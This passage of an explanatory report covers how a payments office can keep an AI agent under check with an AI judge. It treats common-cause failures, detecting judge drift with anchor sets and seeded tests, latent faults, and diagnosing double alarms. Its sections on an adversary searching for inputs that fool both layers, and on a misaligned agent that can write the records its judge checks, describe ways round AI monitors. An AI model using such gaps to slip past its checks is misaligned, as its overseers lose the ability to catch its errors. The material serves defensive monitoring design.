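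Human reviewers can easily lose their independence. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. He concludes that reviewers should record their judgement before seeing the machine's verdict. He also suggests adding known errors to the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who never disagrees with a judge that is known to make mistakes probably isn't checking its verdicts. The reviewer also needs the original order and receipt, because someone who sees only the agent's summary of a payment depends on the agent's interpretation of it.

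### How safety engineers grade separation

Engineers rarely have enough joint failures to measure the dependence between two components directly, so they often estimate it from how well a plant separates them. IEC 61508-6, part of the safety standard mentioned earlier, contains a checklist for this, with about 40 questions according to SINTEF. Each "yes" earns points on two scales, and a table converts the total into a beta factor, β. The questions fall into eight groups, and the table below gives an invented counterpart of each for the payments office.

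| Group in the checklist | A question for the payments office |
|---|---|
| Physical separation | Do the agent and the judge run on separate systems with separate credentials? |
| Diversity and redundancy | Do they differ in model family, evidence and maintainer? |
| Complexity, maturity and experience | Have both versions handled real invoices for several months? |
| Analysis and feedback of data | Does somebody study every joint miss and act on it? |
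| Procedures and human interface | Does a second person approve each change to a prompt? |
| Competence, training and safety culture | Do the staff know how the two layers could fail together? |
| Environmental control | Who can alter the documents that each layer reads? |
| Environmental testing | Has anyone tested both layers on damaged scans and unfamiliar formats? |

The idea that separation comes in degrees carries over to language models, but the points do not. IEC (2010), the body that publishes the standard, describes this part of it as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures. A related checklist in *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* illustrates the degrees. On one of its two scales, components on separate circuit boards can earn 85 points, in separate racks 90, and in separate rooms or buildings 95. For diversity of technology, a computer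 paired with hard-wired electronics can earn 70 points, and an electronic device paired with a mechanical one 100. By analogy, two language models from different vendors would earn less than a language model and a rule engine.

SINTEF also found faults in the IEC checklist. Individual answers affect the result so little that an engineer can separate two components better without changing β. The checklist's ceiling of 10% for sensors may also be too low. At six Norwegian facilities, SINTEF reviewed 54 dangerous hidden failures among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is. Thirteen occurred in three shared events, in which nine, two and two transmitters failed. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. A second method counts every shared event as two failures and gives 13%, and a third gives 18%. All three are above the checklist's maximum, although they rest on only three events.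 So although a good score on a checklist is a reason to expect fewer joint failures, it cannot replace counting them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is even more cautious about scoring software. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital protection systems, says that ordinary design analysis cannot predict how likely a shared software defect is. Redundant systems may be vulnerable if they have any of the following in common: identical requirements or designs, copies of the same software, or hidden dependencies, especially through shared resources. There is a published method for scoring how diverse two systems are, but the NRC warns that it "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for a claim of adequate diversity.

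Reviewers therefore begin by assuming that the shared failure has happened, and examine how the plant would respond. In an afternoon, the payments office can do the same by assuming that the agent proposes payments to a thief and the judge allows them all, then asking what else would stop the money. If nothing would, the office needs another layer of protection, whatever the estimate of β. The NRC also considers the opposite failure, in which a shared defect triggers an unnecessary protective action. For the office, this would be a judge that blocks payments to every supplier on the last day of the month.

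US rules for nuclear reactors favor some kinds of diversity over others. Designers must use techniques such as "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation" as far as practical. A reactor must also have two independent systems for controlling its nuclear reaction. One must use control rods and the other must work on a different design principle, so two makes of control rod would not satisfy the rule. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts that there may be no single solution for every digital system, and in 2023 its commissioners approved a policy that lets applicants use risk analysis to justify having no diverse automatic backup.

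### Whether the extra layer is worth having

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear facilities could make them less secure. He described three ways an extra layer of security can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

An added component can fail in a way that destroys the others. In Sagan's example, 40% of engine failures on an aircraft destroy all the other engines. The aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but makes the effect easy to see. The chance of a crash is 10% with one engine and 8.2% with two, but it rises to 11.5% with three, because the third engine increases the risk of a failure that destroys the others by more than it reduces the risk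 of every engine failing separately. A judge is safer than an engine in this respect if it can only block actions, so the office should not let it make payments, change supplier records or instruct the agent.

The other two mechanisms involve human behavior. People may check less carefully when they know someone else is also checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. People who feel protected may also take larger risks, and Sagan sees the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example of this. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported a delay because of the cold, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal. The cold had made both seals less resilient. A finance director who quadruples the agent's payment limit because the office has just added a judge would make the same mistake.

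Sagan warns of these effects but doesn't measure how strong they are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much depends on the assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances combine independently, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5%, the force gets close to 100%. Bunn adds that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and he recommends exercises to find out which model is right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later found support for two of Sagan's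 three mechanisms, but in a simulation built on Sagan's own hypotheses.

The more likely drawback of using different models for an agent and its judge is added complexity. SINTEF points out that the more kinds of device a facility has, the longer a technician may go without working on a given kind. Similarly, an engineer who maintains prompts for three model families will know each of them less well.

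The money might also be better spent on a single improved judge. If a newer version of the same-family judge described at the start missed 4% of authored cases instead of 8%, and its ρ stayed at 4.4, it would let through 35 bad payments a month. That is half as many as before but still more than the different judge's 30. If its ρ also fell, it could easily let through fewer than the different judge. Running both of the original judges would let through about 10 if their misses were independent, but as many as 30 if the same-family judge also missed everything that the different judge missed. In that case, the same-family judge would add only false alarms. The office can choose between the options by running each one on its list of known joint misses.

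### An adversary who looks for the overlap

Foom magazine covered Dung and Mai's work in an article that also ran on the forum LessWrong, and a reader commented with a more basic objection. The reader argued that studying whether failures are correlated is pointless when an intelligent adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures happen together, but allowed that such analysis might help with current systems. The article's author accepted the criticism.

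In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the joint miss rate is an average over the cases that happen to arrive, but an adversary chooses the case. In the earlier example, where each layer failed on half of its hard inputs and 1% of the rest, the joint rate matched independence when the layers shared a tenth of their hard inputs. On those shared inputs, both layers failed together 25% of the time, so a thief who found them would probably succeed within a few attempts. A measured correlation of zero therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can search for shared hard inputs.

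But the same example shows why separation still matters. If no input is hard for both layers, the thief's best choice works only 0.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.01). Over 20 independent attempts, the thief has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with more than 99% when some hard inputs coincide. Against an adversary, the office should care less about the average overlap than about whether the adversary could find and use any overlap.

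Separate evidence helps because the protection depends on who can write to each record, not on how the judge's model errs. A thief who can write a convincing invoice still has no access to the warehouse's records and would need different means to get it. A fixed limit on the total paid to any new account has a similar advantage, since no document can alter it. Ghanem makes the related point that the power to halt the system from outside survives even if an attacker has compromised every check that runs on the shared models.

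How well this protection works depends on the adversary. Bunn criticises calling a guard force "effective" without specifying the threat. US nuclear facilities have to defend against a design basis threat, which is a stated number of attackers with stated capabilities, and they test their defences with mock attacks. A payments office could write down that it must withstand an outsider who can send any document but cannot log in to its systems. It could then remove any of the judge's sources that such an outsider can change. For example, an outsider can change a supplier register if staff update it from emails without calling the supplier.

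Neither a judge from a different model family nor a three-way match will stop an employee or a misaligned agent who can write the order, the receipt and the register entry. The office then has to separate permissions so that whoever proposes a payment cannot change the records the judge uses to check it.

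## Telling whether the agent, the judge or both have changed

The tests used to choose a judge measure the agent and the judge as they were on the day of testing, and either can change afterwards. Suppose a vendor updates a model that both use. The share of proposed payments that are bad rises from 2% to 4%, and the judge's catch rate, the share of bad payments it blocks, falls from 90% to 45%. The judge still correctly blocks 1.8% of all proposed payments, because 0.04 × 0.45 equals 0.02 × 0.90. But the share of proposed payments that are bad and get through rises elevenfold, from 0.2% to 2.2%.

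The table shows a month of 10,000 payments, with the judge blocking 0.4% of good payments throughout.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments proposed | 200 | 400 |
| Bad payments blocked | 180 | 180 |
| Good payments blocked | 39 | 38 |
| Flags on the dashboard | 219 | 218 |
| Bad payments made | 20 | 220 |

The staff who review the flags notice nothing either, because about four in five flags are correct in both months and the judge allowed the 200 extra bad payments. The exact cancellation in this example is contrived, but a rough offset would also be hard to notice, because a monthly count that averages 219 varies by about 15 either way by chance.

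The office could use the Rogan–Gladen formula to recover the true share of bad payments only if it knew the judge's current error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates these rates from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. More live data does not make up for a small calibration set. In one of the paper's examples, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 cases labelled by people, however many live cases the judge has scored.

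Bajaj (2026) reports in *Evaluation Blindness* that in 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents, the measurement looked normal while the system was failing. Two of Bajaj's six classes of failure are silent in this way by definition, which raises the figure. Bajaj also separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known check would have revealed if someone had installed it. The failure in the payments office is of the second kind.

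Better logging alone would not reveal it. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that records the judge's identity, average scores and alert rate on every run and compares them with past runs. The office might see a new model name in a log like this. But the scores and alert rates all come from the judge, and in this example they would look normal.

### Anchor sets

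The operator can check how well the judge works now by giving it cases that people have already decided. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) builds a monitor around a set of such cases, called anchors. People label the anchors before monitoring starts, and neither the anchors nor their labels change afterwards. At regular intervals, the software sends a randomly chosen anchor to the current judge.

A judge's scores differ from the human labels on some anchors from the beginning, so the monitor checks whether the gap has changed. The judge scores every anchor before monitoring starts, and the average gap becomes the baseline.

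The method works because the anchors do not change when the agent gets worse or a new kind of invoice arrives. An unchanged judge will give them the same scores as before, apart from random variation, so any shift beyond that must come from a change in the judge. "The judge" here means everything that turns a payment into a verdict, including the prompt, the policy file and the text-recognition program. An office that sends its anchors straight to the vendor's API will not notice if somebody deletes a line from the policy file.

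Checking the anchors continuously can cause many false alarms. A common approach is to run a significance test on the most recent scores every time a new one arrives, and to raise an alarm if the result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Each test is another chance for a false alarm, and when Li ran this procedure on streams in which nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in 75% of them.

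Li's test works like a betting game. Suppose the judge missed 10% of the bad anchors at the start. A player begins with €1 and bets, before each re-scoring, that the judge will miss. The player's money is then multiplied by

1 + λ × (result − baseline)

where the result is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 2, a miss multiplies the money by 2.8 and a catch multiplies it by 0.8. As long as the judge still misses 10%, the game is fair, since the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8). By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the money in a fair game has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching €100, however long the game goes on. If the miss rate has risen to 55%, as in the table, the money typically grows by about 59% with each anchor and passes €100 after about ten.

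The player may use earlier anchors to set the size of each bet, but not the anchor about to arrive, because the game would then be unfair. In one of Li's experiments, the judge scored answers on five scales, and the test placed two bets on each scale, one that scores had gone up and one that they had gone down. With an alarm at €100 for each of the ten bets, the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%, however often the operator looked at the anchors.

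### How well the method separated the two

Li tested the monitor on 1,498 answers from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, all with human ratings. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items in which something changed after item 300. Li simulated the change to the judge by lowering its scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the verdicts for the assistants' answers, with 60 runs in each row.

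| What changed | Verdicts with 200 anchors, one re-scored per 5 items | Verdicts with 50 anchors, one re-scored per 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 none, 2 judge | 60 none |
| System | 41 system, 17 none, 2 judge | 40 system, 20 none |
| Judge | 60 judge | 48 system, 12 judge |
| Both | 60 judge | 50 system, 10 judge |

The monitor never attributed a change in the judge to the system when it had plenty of anchors, but it usually did when it had few. A harsher judge lowers both the live scores and the anchor scores, so it can set off both alarms. If the live alarm goes off long before the anchor alarm, the monitor attributes the drop to the system.

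Waiting longer before reaching a verdict reduces errors. In another experiment, Li gave the judge a real prompt with instructions to score more strictly. With a wait of 50 items after the live alarm, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop in scores to the system in 29 of 120 runs on the assistants' answers. Waiting 300 items cut this to 10. On the summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further and the anchors showed the change sooner, the longer wait cut the errors from five to none.

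Li's rule never returns a verdict of "both". It returns "judge" if the anchors raise an alarm in time, because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable. The 60 "judge" verdicts in the last row are therefore correct under the rule, but an operator who read "judge" as "only the judge" would have left a faulty system running in all 60 runs.

A more lenient judge is the greater danger for the payments office, and it was also the harder change to detect. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07. With 50 anchors, the monitor detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200, it detected the change in every run on the assistants' answers and in 83% of runs on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but a lenient judge could not have caused that error, because Li's live monitor reacts only to falling scores.

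The method assumes that the human labels stay correct. If the company changes its policy on freight charges, some labels go out of date, and a judge that follows the new policy will seem to have drifted. Li's test also pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to a change that affects only one, such as payments in foreign currencies.

Each baseline also applies to only one version of the judge, so an operator who deliberately updates the judge needs a new baseline. *Recursive Governance* (2026) similarly says that when a monitor compares an agent's reasoning with a recorded pattern, the old pattern can produce false alarms or a false sense of coverage after a model release. But the office should also keep the original anchor results. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 86% and then to 82%, and someone resets the baseline each time, each drop may be too small to raise an alarm.

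### Changes that an average hides

A judge can change a great deal while its average score on the anchors barely changes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. They separate three kinds of change: the judge may score everything higher or lower, rank the cases differently, or stop distinguishing good cases from bad.

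The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had also become more lenient on average, but correcting for that would have been pointless because the scores no longer carried information. The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could make the two versions' scores match.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into service. The audit checks first whether the judge's scores still separate good cases from bad, then whether the ranking of cases has changed, and finally whether the average score has moved. An operator should not deploy a judge that fails the first check. If the ranking has changed, the operator should re-score old cases or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing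 some of their data, though the audit gave sensible diagnoses on two later pairs of models.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also recommends comparing how the judge ranks the anchors over time. A judge that returns only "allow" or "block" has no ranking, but the office can count the anchors whose verdicts have changed. *RADE* (2026) defines such a measure for whole systems, as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. Suppose a new judge misses five duplicates that the old one caught, and catches five forgeries that the old one missed. Its catch rate is the same, but ten verdicts have changed, and someone can read those ten cases. Some verdicts will change even without an update, so the office should first run the old judge twice to see how many.

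The anchors can also exaggerate a change. On anchors that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, the new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter. On a wider set of proposals, the difference was 0.11 and could have been due to chance. The anchors have to come from the judge's actual work, because the Mistral judge that gave nearly all proposals the same score could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

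### Reading the live flags and the anchors together

Each of the two signals can have moved or stayed steady, which gives four outcomes.

| Live flags | Anchors | Likely explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Neither layer has changed much | Small changes, and bad payments unlike any of the anchors |
| Moved | Steady | The agent or the invoices have changed | Whether the judge is as accurate on the new payments |
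| Moved | Moved | The judge has changed | Whether the agent has changed too |
| Steady | Moved | The judge has changed, and a change in the agent may have offset the effect on the flags | How many bad payments the agent now proposes |

The third row does not establish that the fault lies in the judge alone. Suppose the judge now catches 18 of 40 bad anchors, or 45%, and the month's flags have fallen from 219 to 129. A sound agent with a judge this weak would produce 129 flags, and the Rogan–Gladen formula puts the share of bad payments at 2.0%. But 18 out of 40 is compatible with a catch rate from about 30%, which would put the share of bad payments at 3.0%, to about 60%, which would put it at 1.5%.

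A worse problem than sample size is that the judge's 45% catch rate was measured on old cases, and the agent's current errors may be harder to spot. If the judge catches only 20% of them, the same 129 flags mean that 4.5% of the proposed payments are bad. So once the judge's results on the anchor cases have changed, live flags cannot rule out a change in the agent as well.

They can still give evidence against it. If the anchors show a catch rate of 45% and the flags have stayed at 218, as in the opening example, the formula estimates that 4.0% of payments are bad, with a range of 3.0% to 6.0%. The steady flag count is then a warning, because a change this large in the judge should have reduced it. This doesn't apply if the judge has changed only on kinds of payment that are common among the anchors but rare in the live stream.

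### When the judge is the same but the cases are not

In the second row of the table, steady anchors show that the judge treats old cases as it used to, but they are little evidence of how well it judges new ones. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, define judge drift to include a fixed judge agreeing less with people because the cases have changed.

In one experiment, judges scored streams of 500 chatbot turns from online shops, in which the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. Software revised the judge's prompt at intervals but not between turns 163 and 265, so the judge was the same just before and just after the shift. One judge's average error rose from 0.37 to 0.61 points on a five-point scale. After further revisions it ended at 0.46, a partial recovery. The judge's scores on an anchor set made from the earlier turns would not have changed at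 turn 214.

Another judge's error rose from 0.37 to 0.66, making it 12% less accurate than the original, unrevised prompt. The published percentages imply that the original prompt's error fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 at the shift, because the new cases happened to suit it. Tuning a judge closely to last month's cases can therefore make it less accurate on next month's. All these results come from one benchmark and assume that human ratings arrive immediately.

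A change in the agent can have the same effect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge recognizes 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, so its scores fall by 0.25 points even though the true share rose by two. The error could as easily go the other way, and an agent that writes more persuasive explanations for its bad payments would seem to have improved.

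Anchors taken from the old agent's work cannot reveal this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises that anyone who uses one calibration set for several models should justify it. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one that reflects the new conditions.

Netflix produces fresh cases every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts explaining why a film or series might appeal to a viewer. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, and the majority decides the correct label. The sample includes explanations the judge accepted at once, ones it accepted after revision and ones it rejected, with extra weight on new titles.

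Netflix then compares the judge with its human raters. The judge passes if its score on each measure is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's score. The passing score falls in a difficult week because the raters disagree more, so Netflix does not fail the judge over cases that people also find hard. Under this rule, if three reviewers at a payments office catch 95%, 90% and 85% of bad payments, the judge has to catch at least 80%. If they catch 95%, 80% and 65%, a judge that catches only 50% passes, so the office should probably add a fixed minimum.

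The judge stayed within the limits throughout a five-week test, so the automatic retuning that an alert would start has never run on the live service. The raters found problems that the scores did not reflect, such as explanations that met every criterion but read oddly.

A lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass can come from a change in the text generator or from a stricter judge. Kong and colleagues also suggest attributing it to the generator, but that is safe only if that week's human labels show that the judge hasn't changed.

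For the payments office, the payments that the judge allowed are the most important part of such a sample. In the opening example, a random sample of 300 allowed payments would contain about seven bad ones after the change and fewer than one before it. If the office investigates whenever reviewers find three or more bad payments, it will investigate 96% of the time after the change and about 2% of the time when both layers are sound. These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every bad payment. Reviewing all 300 takes 15 hours at three minutes each.

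### Heartbeats and planted payments

Simpler checks can run more often. A heartbeat check tests every few minutes whether the judge answers on time and in the right format. It detects an outage or an expired password almost at once, but it misses wrong verdicts in the right format. Zhang and Yang's Mistral judge would have passed. None of the 252 replies they checked was malformed, and the judge wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal before giving nearly all of them the same score. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that tools that monitor only errors and delays cannot detect drift.

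The office can improve the heartbeat by including one obviously good payment and one obviously bad one, and checking both verdicts. This would expose a judge that allows everything, but probably not a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 45%, because the bad payments the judge starts to miss are unlikely to be the obvious ones.

In a seeded test, the tester plants known bad payments in the live stream, each addressed to an account the company owns, and counts how many the system stops. With 20 planted payments, a judge with a 90% catch rate should stop about 18, and one with a 45% catch rate about nine. If the office treats 14 or fewer as a failure, it will reach the wrong conclusion about 1% of the time in either case.

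Seeded tests cover every step from the proposal to the blocked transfer, while an anchor test may end at the judge's verdict. The food-ordering agent described earlier had a judge that often detected defects, but the gate did not act on its comments. Anchor tests might have shown that the judge was working, but a planted defect would still have passed the gate. If seeded tests fail while anchor results remain stable, the connection between the judge and the payment system is the first thing to check.

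What a planted case tests also depends on where the tester inserts it. A bad proposal sent straight to the judge tests only the judge. A forged invoice in the agent's inbox tests the agent, and tests the judge only if the agent falls for it. The office needs both kinds. Neither will reveal a type of fraud that the tester has not thought of. Mohammadi's results on authored faults also suggest that a judge could catch every planted case and still miss the agent's own errors.

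### Latent faults and how often to test

A judge can be broken for weeks without any visible harm, because a sound agent gives it little to catch. Car engineers call this a latent fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes it as a fault that causes harm only in combination with others, and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects within a set time. The definition comes from work on ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles.

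ISO 26262 pays particular attention to a fault in a component combined with a fault in the mechanism that guards it. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* classes this as a dual-point failure, in which two independent faults together lead directly to a breach of a safety goal. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published by In Compliance, adds that a correct estimate of a vehicle's hardware failure rate has to include latent faults.

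It matters a great deal whether the agent or the judge fails first. If the agent fails while the judge still works, the number of flags rises and someone investigates. A judge that fails first causes no visible problem until the agent fails too, and by then nothing is left to stop the payments. The office can prevent this by testing the judge often enough to find its fault before the agent fails.

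Suppose the judge breaks silently once in 100 days on average, and the office tests it every 10 days and repairs it at once. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for five days on average:

share of time broken ≈ failures per day × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.01 × 10 ÷ 2 = 5%

With daily tests, the share is 0.5%. Dold's *Multiple fault occurrence time (CET)*, an entry in an industrial manufacturer's glossary, defines the period within which a dangerous combination of faults remains sufficiently unlikely. The period starts from the last time engineers could assume the system was free of faults. A passed test restarts the period only if the test was good enough to justify that assumption.

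Few tests of a judge find every fault. Suppose the daily test finds 80% of the possible faults, and only a quarterly review finds the rest. Those stay hidden for about 45 days on average, so the judge is broken about 9% of the time instead of 0.5%. Running the daily test every hour would barely change this, but a monthly review would reduce it to about 3%.

Small tests also have to be repeated many times to detect a subtle change. In Li's experiment on the assistants' answers, the monitor needed about 100 re-scored anchors to detect the more lenient model. An office that re-scores ten anchors a day would need about ten days to detect a change that subtle.

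So far the arithmetic treats the two faults as independent, as ISO 26262's definition of a dual-point failure does. If the agent also fails once in 100 days, it will fail while the judge is already broken about once in 2,000 days if the office tests the judge every ten days, and about once in 20,000 days if it tests daily. ISO 26262 has a separate term, dependent failures, for failures that are not independent. If one in five of the judge's faults comes from a cause that also degrades the agent, both will fail together about once in 500 days however often the office tests, though more frequent tests will find the failure sooner. In the opening example, the joint failure lets through nearly seven extra bad payments a day, so finding it after half a day instead of five reduces the total from about 33 to about three.

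## What two alarms at once imply

The bank tells the payments office that it has returned an unusual number of transfers. An hour later, the judge fails its daily test on the anchor set. The office now has one alarm about the agent and one about the judge, and it has to act before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Four explanations

A shared cause may have degraded both the agent and the judge, such as a bad edit to the policy file that both load. The failure may have cascaded, if the agent changed and the unchanged judge could not handle its new output. Or two unrelated faults, or a fault and a false alarm, may have happened to occur on the same day.

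The judge alone may also be faulty and make a sound agent look bad. A stricter judge raises more flags, and a more lenient one lets more of the agent's ordinary errors through, which increases the number of returned transfers. In the earlier table of four states, a sound agent with a degraded judge made 160 bad payments a month instead of 20. An office that counted returned transfers could easily blame the agent for that increase.

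| Explanation | Order of onset | Change logs | Scope | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Both faults follow one event | A change that reached both layers | Other systems with the same coupling factor also go wrong | People find more bad proposals than usual |
| Cascade from the agent | The agent's fault comes first | A change to the agent only | The judge fails on new proposals but not on anchors | People find more bad proposals than usual |
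| Faulty judge, sound agent | The judge's fault comes first | A change to the judge only | The judge fails on old cases too | People find the usual share of bad proposals |
| Coincidence | No pattern | Two unrelated changes, or none | The two faults have nothing in common | Confirms one alarm, both or neither |

The order of the alarms is a poor guide to the order in which the faults began. In Li's experiments, the simulated change to the judge always came at the same point in the stream, but the anchor alarm typically came 120 items later when anchors were plentiful and 420 items later when they were few. To find out when each fault began, the office has to work backward through dated records, checking proposals and anchor results until the errors stop.

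Faults with a shared cause do not have to begin together either. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) points out that poor maintenance can cause failures that are close together in time but not simultaneous. A bad policy edit might affect the agent the same day but affect the judge only when its software next restarts.

Change logs are a natural place to look next. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on diagnosing faults in large computer systems, recommends starting with recent changes because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. The scope of a problem can also help locate its cause. In the chapter's example, an internal customer's application had slowed down nearly tenfold, and the customer suspected the platform it ran on. The investigators reasoned that a platform fault should have affected other applications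 too, but none had slowed down. Similarly, if the office suspects that a vendor's serving system is the shared cause, it can check whether its other tools from that vendor have also got worse.

Google advises choosing tests that rule one group of explanations in and another out. A good test for the payments office is to have people check 200 random proposals without using the judge's verdicts. On the earlier figures, about four of the 200 would be bad if the agent is sound, and about 20 if it is degraded. If the office treats ten or more bad proposals as a sign that the agent is degraded, it will be wrong about 1% of the time or less, whether the agent is sound or degraded. At three minutes per proposal, the check takes ten hours of work, which several people can finish in a morning.

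The type of alarm can already rule out an explanation. On that Tuesday, the judge failed on the anchors, which a change in the agent cannot affect. Unless the failed test was a false alarm, the office can nearly rule out a cascade from the agent.

### How likely a coincidence is

Suppose the agent's alarm goes off by itself on one day in 100, and the judge's on one day in 200. If the two are independent, both go off on the same day by coincidence with probability

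1/100 × 1/200 = 1/20,000

If a shared cause sets off both alarms on one day in 1,000, a double alarm is 20 times more likely to come from that cause than from coincidence. The probability of a shared cause is then 95%, assuming these are the only two explanations. If a shared cause does so on only one day in 100,000, coincidence is five times more likely, and the probability of a shared cause falls to 17%.

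Which explanation is more likely depends on how often a shared cause occurs, and the office can hardly measure that. Two years without a double alarm would be compatible with a rate as high as one day in 240. The two explanations are equally likely at one day in 20,000, and showing that the rate is below that would take about 60,000 days, or 164 years, without a double alarm. The office therefore has to rely mainly on its list of coupling factors. If the agent and the judge share a model, a harness and a policy file, the rate is probably closer to one day in 1,000 than to one in 100,000.

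A low probability of coincidence does not establish a shared cause. If a faulty judge monitoring a sound agent also sets off both alarms on one day in 1,000, then a shared cause and a faulty judge each have a probability of about 49%, and coincidence has the remaining 2%.

The calculation also depends on how close together two alarms must be to count as a double alarm. The table uses the same rates as before, with a shared cause on one day in 1,000.

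| Both alarms within the same | Probability by coincidence | Probability from a shared cause | Shared cause compared with coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 times as likely |
| Week | 0.23% | 0.70% | 3 times as likely |
| 30 days | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.8 times as likely |

A wider window makes coincidence a more likely explanation because each alarm has more chances to go off by itself. When the window doubles, the probability of a shared cause roughly doubles, but the probability of a coincidence roughly quadruples. However, an anchor test may need ten days to detect a subtle change, so the office would miss many shared causes if it counted only alarms on the same day. The office should choose the window in advance, based on how long each test takes to detect a fault, because it is easy to pick one that suits a favourite theory afterwards.

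Finding out when each fault began narrows the window again. If the records show that both began within the same hour, and a shared cause would have started them that close together, a shared cause becomes about 480 times more likely than coincidence.

Coincidence is more likely when both alarms tend to occur on the same days. If every alarm falls on the busiest quarter of days, perhaps because most invoices arrive at the end of the month, each alarm is four times as frequent on those days as it is on average. Coincidental double alarms then occur on one day in 5,000, and a shared cause is only five times as likely as coincidence.

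The change logs can shift the odds far in the other direction, toward a shared cause. Suppose the office makes a change that reaches both layers once in 20 days, and the log shows one on the day the faults began. If every shared cause leaves such an entry, this multiplies the odds of a shared cause by 20. Even if shared causes arise on only one day in 100,000, a shared cause is then four times as likely as coincidence. An empty log is much weaker evidence against a shared cause, since a vendor can change a model or its serving system without telling anyone. If the office changes something on most days, finding just any change in the log is weak evidence of a shared cause.

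### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Two simultaneous failures misled experienced engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites and shields them from attacks. Its chief executive describes the incident in detail in a post on the company's blog, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made one query return duplicate rows. Cloudflare used that query to build a file of the traits that a model uses to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that routes traffic could accept at most 200. With the duplicates, the file exceeded the limit and the software crashed. Customers' websites began returning errors at 11:28.

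The fault was hard to recognize because it came and went. The query ran every five minutes on a group of database servers that engineers were gradually updating. It produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated server, so the whole network would recover and then fail again, which was very unusual for an internal error.

Then Cloudflare's status page went down as well. The page runs outside Cloudflare's infrastructure and does not depend on it, so customers can still read it during an outage. Some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both the network and the page. In the incident chat, staff worried that a recent series of very large attacks by the Aisuru botnet, a network of hijacked devices, was continuing. There was no attack. Prince describes the page's failure as a coincidence but does not explain what caused it.

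The inference was understandable. Because the status page shared nothing with the network, an internal fault was unlikely to have brought down both. That left coincidence or an outside cause, and an attacker was the obvious outside cause. SC Media (2025) called the theory logically compelling given Aisuru's recent attacks on Microsoft's cloud. Cloudflare itself initially reported a spike in unusual traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The better separated two systems are, the fewer internal causes can explain a double failure, and the more likely investigators are to suspect chance or an adversary. An operator whose agent and judge have little in common is likely to suspect the same if both fail.

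Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage before they knew the cause. At 13:05, they switched two important services to an older version of the routing software, and errors fell. By 13:37, they were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped the spread of bad files at 14:24, restored most traffic by 14:30 and had everything working by 17:06.

### Responding before the diagnosis

Google likewise advises engineers in a major outage to make the system work as well as it can before looking for the root cause. They should still save logs and other evidence, since emergency changes can destroy it.

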